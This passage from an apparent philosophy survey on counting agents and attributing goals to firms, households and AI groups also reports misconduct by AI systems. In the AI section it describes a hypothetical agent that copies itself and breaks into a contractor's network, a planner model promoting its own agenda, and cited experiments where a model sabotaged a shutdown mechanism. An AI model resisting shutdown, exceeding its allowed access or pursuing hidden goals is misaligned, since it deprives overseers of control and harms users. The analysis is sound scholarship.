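#### Watching and intervening

All these measures come from watching the system, which can mislead us. The last row of the table would be the same if the firm ignored its customers and they happened to like what it had always made. To find out whether the firm responds to its customers, we would have to change what they want and see whether it changes what it makes.

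In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) adds interventions to the theory. The paper studies cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule. It starts with exact copies. If the brothers own two identical saws, any description of one saw's blade also fits the other's, and the same is true of running copies of one AI model. But an intervention can distinguish the saws, because nicking one blade leaves the other sharp.

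Doubrovinski turns this into two conditions, each with a threshold of k bits. An earlier region *transmits* to a later one if a short program can locate the later region and if, for at least three quarters of the possible changes to the earlier region, k bits are enough to work out the change from the later region. The earlier region is *separated* from the later one if, for at least three quarters of the changes, the later region carries at most k bits of information about the change. The paper proves that two systems can go through the same states and still contain different individuals, because the systems would have responded differently to changes that did not occur.

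The threshold affects the count. For one simple rule, the paper proves that a square region with sides of q cells splits into four separate individuals within q steps, and that this split appears over a range of thresholds that grows with q². A split that appears over a wide range of thresholds is a better reason to count four than one that appears at only a single threshold. By the same test, we would expect the brothers to count as two people under almost any threshold, because most of what happens to one does not affect the other. The elder and his notebook would be harder to separate, since he reads it every morning.

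### Counting relative to a frame

There may be no single correct count of agents. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by Abel and colleagues, starts from a definition that Xabier Barandiaran and co-authors proposed in 2009. Under this definition, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts its actions according to them. A frame is the set of choices needed to decide whether something meets these four conditions.

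On where an agent's boundary lies, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may belong with the one who acts and perceives, or with the things acted on. Similarly, the saw is part of what does the cutting while the elder brother is using it, but it is the thing he is working on while he sharpens it.

The source of an action is no easier to identify. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could say that the wall acts by falling, though it seems better to say that the action began with the ball and its operator. As with the bottle cap and its manufacturer, the answer depends on which variables we include. Appealing to goals or adjustment raises familiar problems, because any behaviour fits some goal and a fixed rule may or may not count as adaptive.

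Abel and colleagues then reason that if each of the four conditions depends on a frame, so does agency, which is the four together. That step needs more support, because whether all four hold together could stay the same across frames even if each condition varies. Perhaps in every frame that draws a boundary around a rock tightly enough to exclude the people throwing it, the rock also doesn't count as the source of its actions. Rocks would then not be agents in any sensible frame, while a carpenter might be an agent in all of them. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and what they have shown fits the weaker claim that some systems count as agents in one reasonable frame and not in another.

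The boundary also differs from the other three conditions, as they acknowledge. If we draw the line around the elder brother and then around the elder brother and his saw, we may have picked out two agents rather than given two answers about one agent. In that case, frames don't reduce the number of agents, and somebody who accepts every frame at once still has Trim's overlapping circles. The frame view adds the advice to use one frame at a time, so that the number is definite whenever we count.

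Its main weakness is that it still lacks a rule for choosing a frame. Abel and colleagues suggest only that one might build on Dennett and prefer the frame that predicts or explains best. That would already exclude many frames, such as one that treats the man without one hair as a separate agent, since it predicts nothing that a simpler frame misses. But including the notebook in the frame lets us predict that the man will make the wrong tables if he loses it.

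Another sign of a good frame is that small changes to it don't change the answer. If the firm counts as an agent when we record its work by the day but not by the hour, we should be suspicious. Doubrovinski's definitions meet a stricter version of this test, since they identify the same individuals under any computable translation that preserves which parts of the system someone could change and what would follow. So the answer doesn't depend on how we label or arrange the cells, though it still depends on which interventions we allow.

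How many agents to count also depends on why we are asking. An employer working out wages needs a frame that treats the brothers as two agents, and a bank deciding whether to renew the loan needs one that treats the firm as a single agent, but neither has to think the other's frame is wrong.

### The carpenters, the saw and the firm

The four approaches give quite different results for the workshop:

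| | Count them all | Keep only the strongest | Grade by self-prediction | Choose a frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each brother | an agent | an agent unless the firm displaces him, but without his hands and eyes | a high score | an agent in nearly any useful frame |
| A brother with the saw | a further agent | probably excluded, because the saw is a weak link | at least the brother's score | an agent when the question is who can cut wood |
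| The saw alone | an agent, if influence is enough | probably not, though nobody has calculated its Φ | some score, because it stays much as it was | a tool in most frames |
| The firm | a further agent | an agent only if it displaces the brothers | at least either brother's score, if we describe it in full | an agent when the question is who owes the bank |
| Total | seven from these parts alone | most likely two | none until we set a threshold | depends on the question |

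The exclusion rule gives the neatest count, but it measures something other than influence, and whether the younger brother counts as an agent then depends on whether the elder does. Grading is more useful if we measure what a whole adds beyond its parts, and test this by intervening. Even then, grading depends on someone's choice of variables and threshold, and can't replace that choice.

Choosing a frame for each question seems the most defensible policy, as long as we don't add up results from different frames. The law already works in a similar way. A customer hurt by a collapsing chair may be able to sue both the firm and the brother who made it, but can't normally collect the full damages twice.

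## What an organisation or other group can be said to want

People who work for the firm or compete with it have more reason to ask what it wants than the bank that renews the brothers' loan, which needs to know who will repay it. Trim starts from *preference independence*, his claim that belonging to a composite implies nothing about how the part's preferences relate to the whole's.

One of Trim's examples is an employee who helps an organisation abolish his job. Suppose the brothers hire a sawyer and later ask him to help install a machine that will do his work. He helps because he needs the wages, although the work brings his dismissal closer. Trim's other example is an unhappy couple who would both be better off if they separated. He counts their relationship as an outcome influencing system in its own right, and writes that it "seems to prefer that the two people suffer".

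Preference independence is hard to dispute as a point of logic, because you can't deduce a person's aims from the fact that they work for a firm. In practice, the aims of organisations and their members are often related, because people avoid organisations whose aims they can't stand and organisations choose whom to admit.

The sawyer's case shows that a member can want something different from the organisation, but not that the firm has a preference of its own, since both brothers may want the machine. The couple's case would show more, because neither partner wants the suffering, so a preference for it could belong only to the relationship. But the evidence for such a preference is much weaker, since all we know is that the suffering continues. Perhaps each partner stays because moving out is expensive, and they quarrel because they are badly matched. The suffering would then be an effect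 of the relationship that nothing in it promotes.

One way to find out is to remove a cause of the suffering and see whether something brings the suffering back. Suppose the couple quarrel about money and then inherit a fortune. If they become happier, the misery was probably a side effect. If they start quarrelling just as bitterly about their relatives, and find a new subject whenever they lose an old one, that is some evidence that the pattern maintains itself. Trim accepts this kind of burden of proof, but considers behavioural evidence weaker than finding the preference encoding itself.

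### Reading purposes off results

Stafford Beer, a management consultant and cyberneticist, is known for the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", which would make such tests unnecessary. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, defends it as a way of understanding institutions and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce. On this view "the machine is never broken", so the purpose of a workshop that delivers half its tables late would be to deliver half its tables late.

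The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) in 2025, then answered his critics in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. His main example is a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients. One reader defended the slogan by arguing that a hospital built to cure 99% would look completely different. Alexander replied that we can predict how the hospital will respond to proposals by assuming that it aims to cure as many people as it can, but not by assuming that it aims to cure 66%. If someone offers the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more people, it will eventually adopt it. If the cure rate is heading for 70% and someone suggests getting a doctor to start drinking again to bring it back to 66%, the hospital will fire whoever suggested it.

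This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on trusting what the hospital's managers say. The two hypotheses fit the hospital's record equally well and make different predictions only when somebody proposes a change. The slogan is wrong for the same reason that it's wrong to say a bottle cap wants to keep water in.

Side effects cause a similar problem. New York's buses carry people and emit carbon dioxide. One critic suggested that the emissions are as much part of the system's purpose as the journeys, since its managers knew about the emissions and went ahead anyway. Alexander asks us to imagine a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide through a network of pipes, along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. The department and the bus system both produce transport and emissions, but they aim at different things. We could tell them apart by offering both free clean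 engines. The bus system would accept them, while the department would refuse them or burn extra fuel to make up for the lost emissions.

Another critic, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed much the same test using the Catholic principle of double effect, which distinguishes harm that someone intends from harm they foresee but don't intend. She asks whether the system would happily switch if it could do the good without the bad. Alexander found this interesting, but pointed out that "the system" may not have one answer. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. The board, the donors and the junior staff would agree to the change, but the chief executive would not. The charity's present behaviour is a compromise among them. One could still get an answer by making the offer and seeing what the charity did, but that answer might depend on who had the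 most influence that year, and would then be a poor guide to what the charity will do next.

Some defenders of the slogan meant something more limited. Organisations often excuse bad results by restating their good intentions, and one reader thought Beer had wanted a reply to clients who did this. He argued that once the people in charge know what a system produces and choose to continue it, they have accepted those results. This seems true if they had a better option, but accepting a result is still different from pursuing it, just as the elder brother accepts sawdust without trying to produce it.

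Others cited the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's Iron Law, which they took to mean that people employed to solve a problem acquire an interest in keeping it going. Alexander replied by asking whether there would be fewer fires if we abolished the fire department. There obviously would not, but his question compares the department only with having no department. A fire department could prevent thousands of fires and still lobby against sprinklers that would make half its stations unnecessary. We would have to see how it responds to the sprinklers to find out whether it wants fires to continue.

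The slogan also doesn't specify what counts as one system. In San Francisco, as Alexander understands it, some groups try to build shelters for homeless people, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Their efforts partly cancel out, which prolongs homelessness. If we treat all the groups as one system, its purpose seems to be to preserve homelessness, although each group is doing roughly what it claims to do. The apparent purpose therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary, even when nothing in the city changes.

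The most defensible version comes from the systems theorist Donella Meadows, whom another reader quoted. She wrote that "purposes are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals", and recommended watching a system for a while. The reader added that some systems adapt when people push against them and keep moving towards the same result, even though nobody intended it. Alexander agreed that this made sense for systems that nobody designed, but for governments he would also use stated aims, lobbying records and knowledge of what officials believe. When the United States banned exports of advanced chips to China, an observer who looked only at the effects couldn't have ruled out that the president wanted to protect the Chinese from bad products. That is fair, but what officials say is also behaviour, and we can test it like any other behaviour, by checking whether it predicts what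 they do when circumstances change.

### Groups that hold views of their own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a higher standard in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They count a group as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how things should be, and the capacity to process these states and act on them. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, places this account in a longer dispute. Peter French had argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules combine the intentions of individuals into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that a corporation's actions always begin with its members. He thought that only people have minds in which intentions literally exist, so a corporation has only "as if" intentions.

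List and Pettit's reason for disagreeing is that a group may have to hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose the brothers have taken on a third partner, and a hotel offers the firm an order for a hundred chairs. All three agree that they should accept if they can get enough oak (P) and can finish by June (Q), and not otherwise. They vote:

| | P: enough oak | Q: finished by June | P and Q |
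|---|---|---|---|
| Elder brother | yes | yes | yes |
| Younger brother | yes | no | no |
| Third partner | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each partner's views are consistent, a majority believes there is enough oak, a majority believes there is enough time, and a majority denies that there is enough of both. This is the *discursive dilemma*. The firm couldn't act on all three results, since the first two are reasons to accept the order and the third is a reason to refuse it.

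*Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives a legal version that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1993. Three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial, which the law requires if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant confessed under duress. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the judges vote on the outcome, they grant the retrial by two to one, but if they vote on each ground separately, they reject both by two to one and there is no retrial.

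#### Ways out

A firm can avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether to take the order. It then has no collective view about oak or time, so it may struggle to explain a refusal to the hotel. It could also let one partner decide everything, in which case the firm's view is that partner's view.

A third possibility is to require more than a simple majority. A consistent partner can accept at most two of the three statements "P", "Q" and "not both", so the shares of the group that accept them add up to at most 2 and can't all be above 2/3. If the firm adopts only statements that more than two-thirds of its members accept, it will therefore never adopt all three. But this rule can leave the firm undecided. In a firm of three, more than two-thirds means everybody, and these partners don't all agree about any of the statements, so the firm would take no position. The threshold also has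 to rise with the number of conditions. For n conditions and their conjunction, it is n/(n + 1).

List and Pettit are most interested in the solution of voting on the premises and letting the conclusion follow. The firm holds that there is enough oak and enough time, so it accepts the order, although two of its three partners think it shouldn't. This may happen without anyone planning it. If the partners voted on oak in January and on time in February, by March they must either accept the order against the wishes of the majority or go back on something the firm has already told its suppliers.

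A group can even make a decision that all its members reject. Suppose there is a third condition, that the hotel will pay on time (R), and each partner doubts a different condition and accepts the other two. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so a firm that votes on the premises takes the order, although all three partners think it should refuse. This strong form of preference independence is impossible in Lee and colleagues' model, which averages the members' distributions, because a composite there can never reverse a ranking that all its members share. Whether it can hold therefore depends on how the group makes its decisions.

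List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike and produce complete and consistent views whatever consistent views the members hold. To guarantee consistency, a group has to give up one of the other conditions. Voting on premises gives up equal treatment of propositions, because members don't vote on the conclusion itself.

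#### How much this shows

A group that votes on premises gives its members a reason to lie. The younger brother, who thinks there is plenty of oak but too little time, can see that the firm is about to take an order it can't finish. If he votes "no" on oak, the premise fails and the firm refuses the order. The firm then records the view that there isn't enough oak, which only one partner believes. If members often do this, the group's beliefs stop reflecting its members' evidence and become less useful for predicting what the group will do.

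The workshop example suggests that the members of a firm can decide it should be consistent before the firm is itself an agent. Each partner, for his own reasons, wants a firm that suppliers and banks can trust, so each can agree to the rule. Consistency can then be what turns the firm into an agent, which would be impossible if the firm had to be one already in order to care about contradictions. Pettit (2023) includes the members' part in his list of what group agency requires: flexibility of purpose, acquiescence by individuals, authorising a voice, constructing a voice and a capacity for commitment.

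Velasquez could accept all this and still call the firm's view an "as if" belief, because the only minds in the workshop are the partners'. This makes little difference to predicting what the firm will do. The hotel will get its chairs because of the January and February votes, and someone who knew only what each partner thought about the order would predict a refusal. But knowing the partners' views on each condition and the rule for combining them would be enough to predict the outcome correctly. The dilemma shows that a group's view can differ from its members' views on the same question, but not that the group's view has any source besides its members' views and the rule for combining them.

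A group's goals can be inconsistent in the same way as its beliefs. Suppose the elder brother prefers tables to chairs and chairs to benches, the younger prefers chairs to benches and benches to tables, and the third partner prefers benches to tables and tables to chairs. By two votes to one, the firm prefers tables to chairs, chairs to benches and benches to tables. Whatever it makes, a majority of the partners would rather it made something else. The firm has no first choice unless it has some further rule, such as a set order for voting on the options.

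### Whether couples shop as one person would

Economists often treat a household as a single buyer with settled tastes. Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori tested this in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998) by comparing people who lived alone with couples, using Canadian surveys of household spending.

The test looks at how purchases respond to prices. Suppose the price of coffee rises by a pound a kilo, and the buyer receives just enough extra money to be no worse off. She will probably buy a little less coffee and perhaps a little more tea. Write S(tea, coffee) for the change in the amount of tea she buys, and S(coffee, tea) for the change in her coffee when the price of tea rises instead. For a buyer with one consistent ranking of what she might buy, small price changes must satisfy

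S(tea, coffee) = S(coffee, tea).

So if the rise in the price of coffee leads her to buy 20 grams more tea, the same rise in the price of tea must lead her to buy 20 grams more coffee. The proof starts from the least amount of money that would keep her equally well off at any given prices. Both numbers come from differentiating that amount twice, once with respect to each price, and they are equal because the order of differentiation makes no difference.

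As far as the economists could tell from the statistical tests, the people living alone met this condition and the couples did not. The single people serve as a control. If the condition had failed for them too, the problem would probably have been in the data or in the economists' equations.

Browning and Chiappori then tried a weaker assumption, which is that the two partners waste nothing: no other way of spending the money would make one better off without making the other worse off. They made no assumption about how couples settle disagreements. A change in prices can now affect purchases by a second route, because it may give one partner more say. For example, if a price rise makes one partner's wages more important to the household, that partner's tastes may count for more. The effect of the price of good j on purchases of good i becomes

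S(i, j) = T(i, j) + u(i) × v(j),

where T is symmetric, as it would be for one buyer, v(j) is how far the price of j shifts the balance between the partners, and u(i) is how much purchases of i change when the balance shifts. All the asymmetry has to pass through the one balance between two people, which is what makes the formula testable. It needs at least five goods, since with four or fewer every set of purchases that exhausts the budget and depends only on relative prices satisfies it. The couples' spending was consistent with this condition.

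This result is useful for Trim's claim because it comes from choices rather than from anyone's description of the household. A couple can affect what the shops sell just as a single buyer does, yet the couple may not be trying to satisfy a single ranking, because each partner has their own and the balance between them shifts. If the balance never shifted, the couple would maximise a fixed mixture of both partners' satisfaction and would pass the test for one buyer. So passing the test wouldn't show that a household had wants of its own, or that its members agreed, since one of them might always get their way.

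### When one agent can stand in for several

Jørgensen and colleagues use a similar idea in their causal account of collective agency. They count a group as an agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The members need not share intentions or even goals. This criterion is stricter than Dennett's intentional stance because the predictions must also hold when someone intervenes.

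Their method compares two causal models. The detailed model contains every member, and the simple one replaces the group with a single decision-maker. Two translations connect them. The first turns events in the detailed model into events in the simple one: "the elder made six legs and the younger made a top" might become "the firm made a table". The second does the same for interventions, so that "both brothers now earn more from chairs" might become "the firm now earns more from chairs". The simple model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one if

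the detailed model's results after an intervention, once translated = the simple model's results after the translated intervention.

This must hold for every intervention that has a translation, and also when nobody intervenes. In the strong version, every intervention on the simple model's mechanisms must also correspond to something someone could do in the detailed model. The last step is to check whether the single decision-maker always responds in the best way for some goal, and whether its behaviour ever changes. The second check excludes trivial agents with constant goals.

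#### The forecaster and the maker

Kenton and colleagues left open whether an actor and its critic can be described as one agent that pursues the actual reward, and the method shows that they can. In the simplest case, each of two actions leads to a good or bad state with some probability, and each state yields a reward with some probability. The critic's best prediction for an action is the true chance of a reward, so the actor picks the action with the higher chance. A single agent pursuing the reward would pick the same action, however someone altered the probabilities. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is therefore a strong abstraction.

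The same applies to the brothers when the younger makes whatever the elder's forecasts favour, so the firm pursues sales although neither brother does. But the proof assumes that the forecasts are always as good as possible, and the simple model does not include interventions on the forecaster. If a rival bribes the elder to praise benches, the firm will make benches that nobody buys, which a single agent pursuing sales would not do. The firm is therefore one agent with respect to changes in the market, but not changes within the firm.

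#### Wanting the same thing is not enough

Suppose both brothers want only to maximise the firm's profit, and each has to choose a style for his half of a dining set without consulting the other. The profit is 2 if both choose carved, 1 if both choose plain, and 0 if they choose differently, because a mismatched set doesn't sell. Carved–carved is best, but plain–plain is also stable, because a brother who expects the other to choose plain can't do better by choosing carved. A single agent choosing for both would always pick carved. The simple model therefore predicts one result where the detailed model allows two, so the abstraction fails.

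Jørgensen and colleagues can treat the brothers as one agent if each instead picks the style that would be best once the other had adapted to it, because both then choose carved. Shared goals therefore don't make a group an agent unless the members also have some way to coordinate. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, assume in their algorithm that decisions with a shared utility belong to one agent.

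A further result is that a group can be an agent only in the trivial sense if none of its members would change their policies whatever happened, provided that the simple model distinguishes all the situations the members respond to. For example, the younger brother might always make chairs in dry weather and tables in wet weather, and nothing could change this habit. If the model leaves out the weather, the firm will appear to be adapting to something in a dry year.

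#### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulate five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and dislikes the world's total pollution. The citizens of each country use a voting rule to set its pollution. The researchers then reduce how much individual citizens value pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and try to predict the result by treating each country as a single agent whose goal has the same form as a citizen's. They train a neural network to map changes in citizens' preferences to changes in the countries' goals.

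They compare three rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments make it worthwhile for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level that maximises their total benefit. Under median voting, it picks the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn by lot decides. The errors below are averages over the tests, added up across the five countries, and the baseline always predicts that the campaign will change nothing:

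| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents removes 95% of the error under the first rule and 89% under the second, but does worse than the baseline under the third.

The result for the first rule was certain in advance, because a sum of the citizens' benefits has the same mathematical form as a single citizen's. The result for the median rule is more interesting but harder to interpret. In the model, a country's pollution is

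q = α/2 − δQ,

where Q is the world's total, α reflects how much the country values its own pollution and δ how strongly it reacts to the total. The network may set α afresh after every change in the citizens' preferences. Whatever the countries do, some values of α fit exactly, namely α = 2(q + δQ). A low error therefore shows mainly that the network could learn how the citizens' preferences affect pollution. It would be better evidence of agency if each country's α could depend only on its own citizens. A campaign in France could then alter what Germany does, but not what Germany is taken to want.

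The random dictator fails because it doesn't give a country a goal that lasts from one draw to the next. Once we know who won the draw, though, each country behaves exactly like a single agent, because it does what that person wants. An organisation whose aims change completely with every new chief executive is in much the same position.

### A target without an agent

A 2026 proposal is meant to allow talk of goals while avoiding most of the dispute about agency. It defines a *macroagent* as an optimisation process with agentic subsystems. Teams, companies, countries, markets and the scientific community all qualify, but under the proposal they are usually not agents. Only a macroagent with extremely high internal coherence might also be an agent. Because the proposal leaves "agent" undefined, the distinction between agents and macroagents is partly a matter of terminology.

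It describes a macroagent by its *memory*, the information its members share because they belong to it; its *mechanisms*, the rules for how members interact and how those rules are enforced; and its *agentic subsystems*, the members themselves. A car manufacturer's memory includes product designs and financial records, and its mechanisms include hiring, budgets and who reports to whom. For the brothers' firm, the memory would be the order book and whatever the brothers told each other about the business, and the mechanisms would be the partnership agreement and the terms of the loan.

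Together with the members' own values, these determine incentives, which may favour results that few members want. Most researchers might agree that somebody should repeat an important experiment, but if journals and funders reward novelty, each researcher has a reason to leave it to the others. Similarly, a company may pursue profit with fewer scruples than most of its employees would. On this proposal, a macroagent's *optimisation target*, what it optimises for as a whole, needn't be a sensibly weighted sum of its members' values. This is close to preference independence, but it includes a mechanism, which Trim's version lacks.

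The proposal is less helpful for identifying the target. On its account, many companies may aim roughly at long-term value for shareholders, while a department in a large organisation may aim mostly at a bigger budget and do its job well only as a means to that. Both claims are plausible, but results alone could be misleading in either case. A department's budget might grow because it does good work, for example. To find out whether the department aims at the budget or the work, someone would have to offer it a way to do the same work with less money. This experiment is needed whether the aim is called a "target" or a "preference". Not every large group has a target. According to the proposal, human civilisation probably doesn't pursue anything coherently enough to qualify.

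### What would show that the firm wants to make tables

Suppose the brothers' workshop has supplied most of the tables in its town for ten years. Without it, the town would have fewer tables or more expensive ones. That influence is enough to hold the firm partly responsible for the tables, or to expect a shortage if it closes. But it isn't evidence that the firm wants to make tables, since the firm also reliably makes sawdust, and we wouldn't infer from that that it wants to make sawdust.

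Stronger evidence would come from how the firm responds to obstacles. If the oak runs out and the firm switches to beech, or the van breaks down and the brothers hire another, then something in the workshop is keeping table production going. We can then ask what the tables are for. Suppose chairs become more profitable. If the firm switches to chairs within a month, tables were only a means to money. If it keeps making tables until it has paid off the loan and then switches, they were a means of meeting the loan's terms.

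The goal might still be the brothers' rather than the firm's. Both might want the money for themselves, and "the firm wants to repay its loan" might be shorthand for that. To separate the firm's goal from theirs, we would have to change the members while keeping the firm's rules and records the same, then change the rules and records while keeping the members. Suppose the brothers sell the firm, and the new owners dislike making tables but continue because of the contracts they have taken over. The goal then depends more on the contracts than on the people. If the new owners ignore the contracts and build boats instead, the goal depended on the brothers. Most organisations are too large to experiment on in this way, but a new chief executive, a change in the law or an expired contract can serve as a rough substitute.

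The sawyer can test what the firm wants by offering to cut planks for no more than the machine would cost. If the brothers keep him on, the firm wanted cheap planks, and dismissing him would have been a side effect. If they install the machine anyway, he has learned that cost was not the whole reason, but not yet whether the rest of the reason was the firm's or the brothers' own.

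## Groups made of people and AI systems

The sawyer's machine only cuts planks, but the brothers could also hand some of their planning to a language model. A model differs from a new employee in ways that matter for counting agents. A company can start a thousand instances of a model in the morning, lend some to customers and stop them all by evening. It can merge the notes of two instances into one, or replace the model halfway through a job and let the new one carry on. People and machines can also split work that a single agent would normally do alone.

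### Dividing an agent's work

One proposal divides agency into four functions: having goals, being aware of the situation, planning, and having the power to act, which includes tools, money and employees. A person usually combines all four, but they can also be split between parties. Someone who asks a friend how to handle a difficult landlord has the goal and acts on it, but gets the plan from the friend. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which is the patient's.

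Suppose a hotel owner wants to seat sixty guests at breakfast. She gives a language model her budget and the measurements of the room, the model plans the tables and chairs, and the brothers' firm builds them. The owner supplies the goal, the model the plan, and the firm the power to act. Each has part of the awareness. The owner knows that many of her guests travel alone, the model has general knowledge about furniture, and the brothers know that this month's oak is damp. If the owner forgets to mention a pillar, the model may put a table where the pillar stands, and nobody will notice until the furniture is delivered.

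We can measure the influence of the owner, the model and the brothers in bits. Say the owner can ask for a breakfast room or a bar, the model can choose among four layouts for either, and the brothers can use oak or beech. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 possible results, or 4 bits, of which the owner has 1, the model 2 and the brothers 1. We can add their bits together because nobody's choice limits anyone else's. The model has the most influence by this measure, but that doesn't make the breakfast room the model's project. If the owner asks for a bar instead, the model changes its plan and the brothers change what they build, but if the model changes the layout, the owner's goal stays the same.

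The causal test of Kenton and colleagues, which checks whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects, is more informative. If guests stopped eating breakfast, the owner would change the order, but the model would go on planning breakfast tables until she told it. The model would revise the plan if she reported that the tables wouldn't fit through the door, and the brothers would switch to beech if the oak cracked. Each responds to a different consequence, and together they respond to all of them, as long as they keep one another informed.

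The arrangement also creates a risk that a single agent doesn't face, because the planner may have goals of its own. Suppose every plan the model draws up includes an expensive varnish. This could be a habit left over from training, or the developer could have a deal with the varnish maker. The owner could test this by asking for furniture that must stay unvarnished. If the varnish is only a habit, the model should drop it, but a model that keeps giving new reasons for it is promoting something she didn't ask for. A planner doesn't have to share the goal it plans for. A householder, for example, can work out how he would burgle his own house in order to choose better locks. It is less clear whether developers can build a very capable planner that has no goals of its own.

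### Seventeen copies or one agent

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets a Claude agent speed up her internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT model and work with a group of small, cheap Qwen models. Three months later, the FBI knocks on the door because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen instances no longer exist, and nobody will claim the Claude instance that approved the connection. The original Claude and its copies might be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

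Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two reasons for wanting an answer. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a person who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI instances into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give those units reasons to behave well. They illustrate thick identification with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as either one succeeds, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, and the law has to punish them together. The right way to count the twins therefore depends on how their goals are connected.

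Arbel and colleagues propose counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. They borrow from John Locke the idea that mental states belong to the same thinker if they tend to interact as mental states do. The instances needn't be conscious, as long as they behave as if they had beliefs and desires. If the fifth copy finds a faulty router and the ninth immediately changes its plan, the two look like parts of one bundle. If the fifth copy stops without telling anyone, the discovery belonged only to that copy.

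Most swarms probably fall in between, because their members share some files and not others. Arbel and colleagues admit that the bundles are very difficult to find in such cases. Copying makes this harder, because a developer can copy only a model's weights (the numbers set during training), or also its instructions and the conversation so far. Two copies may therefore share nearly all of the original's memory or hardly any. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide, since two instances can act alike for different reasons.

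Even identical copies of a model needn't share a goal in the relevant sense. A model that wants the user to get help should be content if a copy provides it, but a model that wants to be the one who helps should not, just as someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies, but the added words also made the shutdown sound more final. A more informative experiment would compare permanently shutting down the only copy with permanently shutting down one copy among many.

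#### What influence would count

A definition by influence starts by asking what would change if we changed one copy, or all of them. Suppose each of the seventeen has a 30% chance of finding the contractor's network, independently of the others, and one discovery is enough to connect the house to it. The probability that the house connects is

1 − 0.7¹⁷ ≈ 0.998.

With sixteen copies it would be about 0.997. If we measure a copy's influence by removing it, each has an influence of about 0.001, because the other sixteen can substitute for it, as the one master standing behind Filan's Go player could for him. These influences add up to only 0.017 across all seventeen copies. If we instead compare one copy working alone with no copies at all, each has an influence of 0.3, and they add up to 5.1. Neither total is close to the swarm's 0.998.

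Anyone who wants to prevent the break-in should therefore look for something that changes all the copies at once, such as their shared instructions, so it makes sense to treat the seventeen copies as one agent. But if only the ninth copy can alter the router's settings and the others just take measurements, stopping the ninth is enough, and we should treat it as a separate agent. The number of agents we count depends on the outcome and on what we can change.

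This is less than Arbel and colleagues want. A penalty works only on something that cares about it, and influence alone doesn't show what an agent cares about. But investigators can often test influence directly by running the same job again with one instance altered, which nobody can do with a committee of people. Random variation and changes to the internet would make the comparison imperfect.

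### Telling a group from a collection

Several AI instances may form an integrated group or merely happen to work on the same thing. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for this difference with a guessing game. A computer picks a hidden number, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the group succeeds if the proposals add up to the hidden number. The agents can't see one another's proposals and don't know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

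If the hidden number is 57 and all ten agents propose 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all move up to 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Ten agents that always act alike can never succeed, because their total is always a multiple of ten. They need a split such as three agents at 5 and seven at 6, but they can't discuss who should propose which number.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each also received a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

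#### Measuring synergy

The experiment tests for *synergy*, which is information that several variables provide together but not separately. In the earlier example of the firm that switches product whenever a customer complains, yesterday's product and the complaint predict today's product only in combination. If two agents always made the same guess, and either guess was enough to predict the next round, the information would be *redundant*.

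One of Riedl's measures divides the information that two agents' guesses give about their next pair of guesses:

information from both = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergistic.

Another measure covers the whole group. If V is the group's error (its total minus the hidden number) and Xₖ is how far agent k's guess lies from an equal share of that number, then

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

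A positive S means that the group's current error gives more information about its future error than the sum of what each individual guess gives separately. A negative S doesn't rule out synergy, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for each agent that carries it. If ten agents moved in step and each perfectly predicted the same single bit, S would be 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl also compared the results with records shuffled to break either the link between agents and their roles or the alignment in time between agents.

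#### Results

After corrections for small samples, both measures were above zero in all three conditions, so even the agents that knew only the rules showed some synergy. The evidence is stronger for all the groups taken together than for any single group. On the second measure, only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, which is less than the 5% or so expected by chance.

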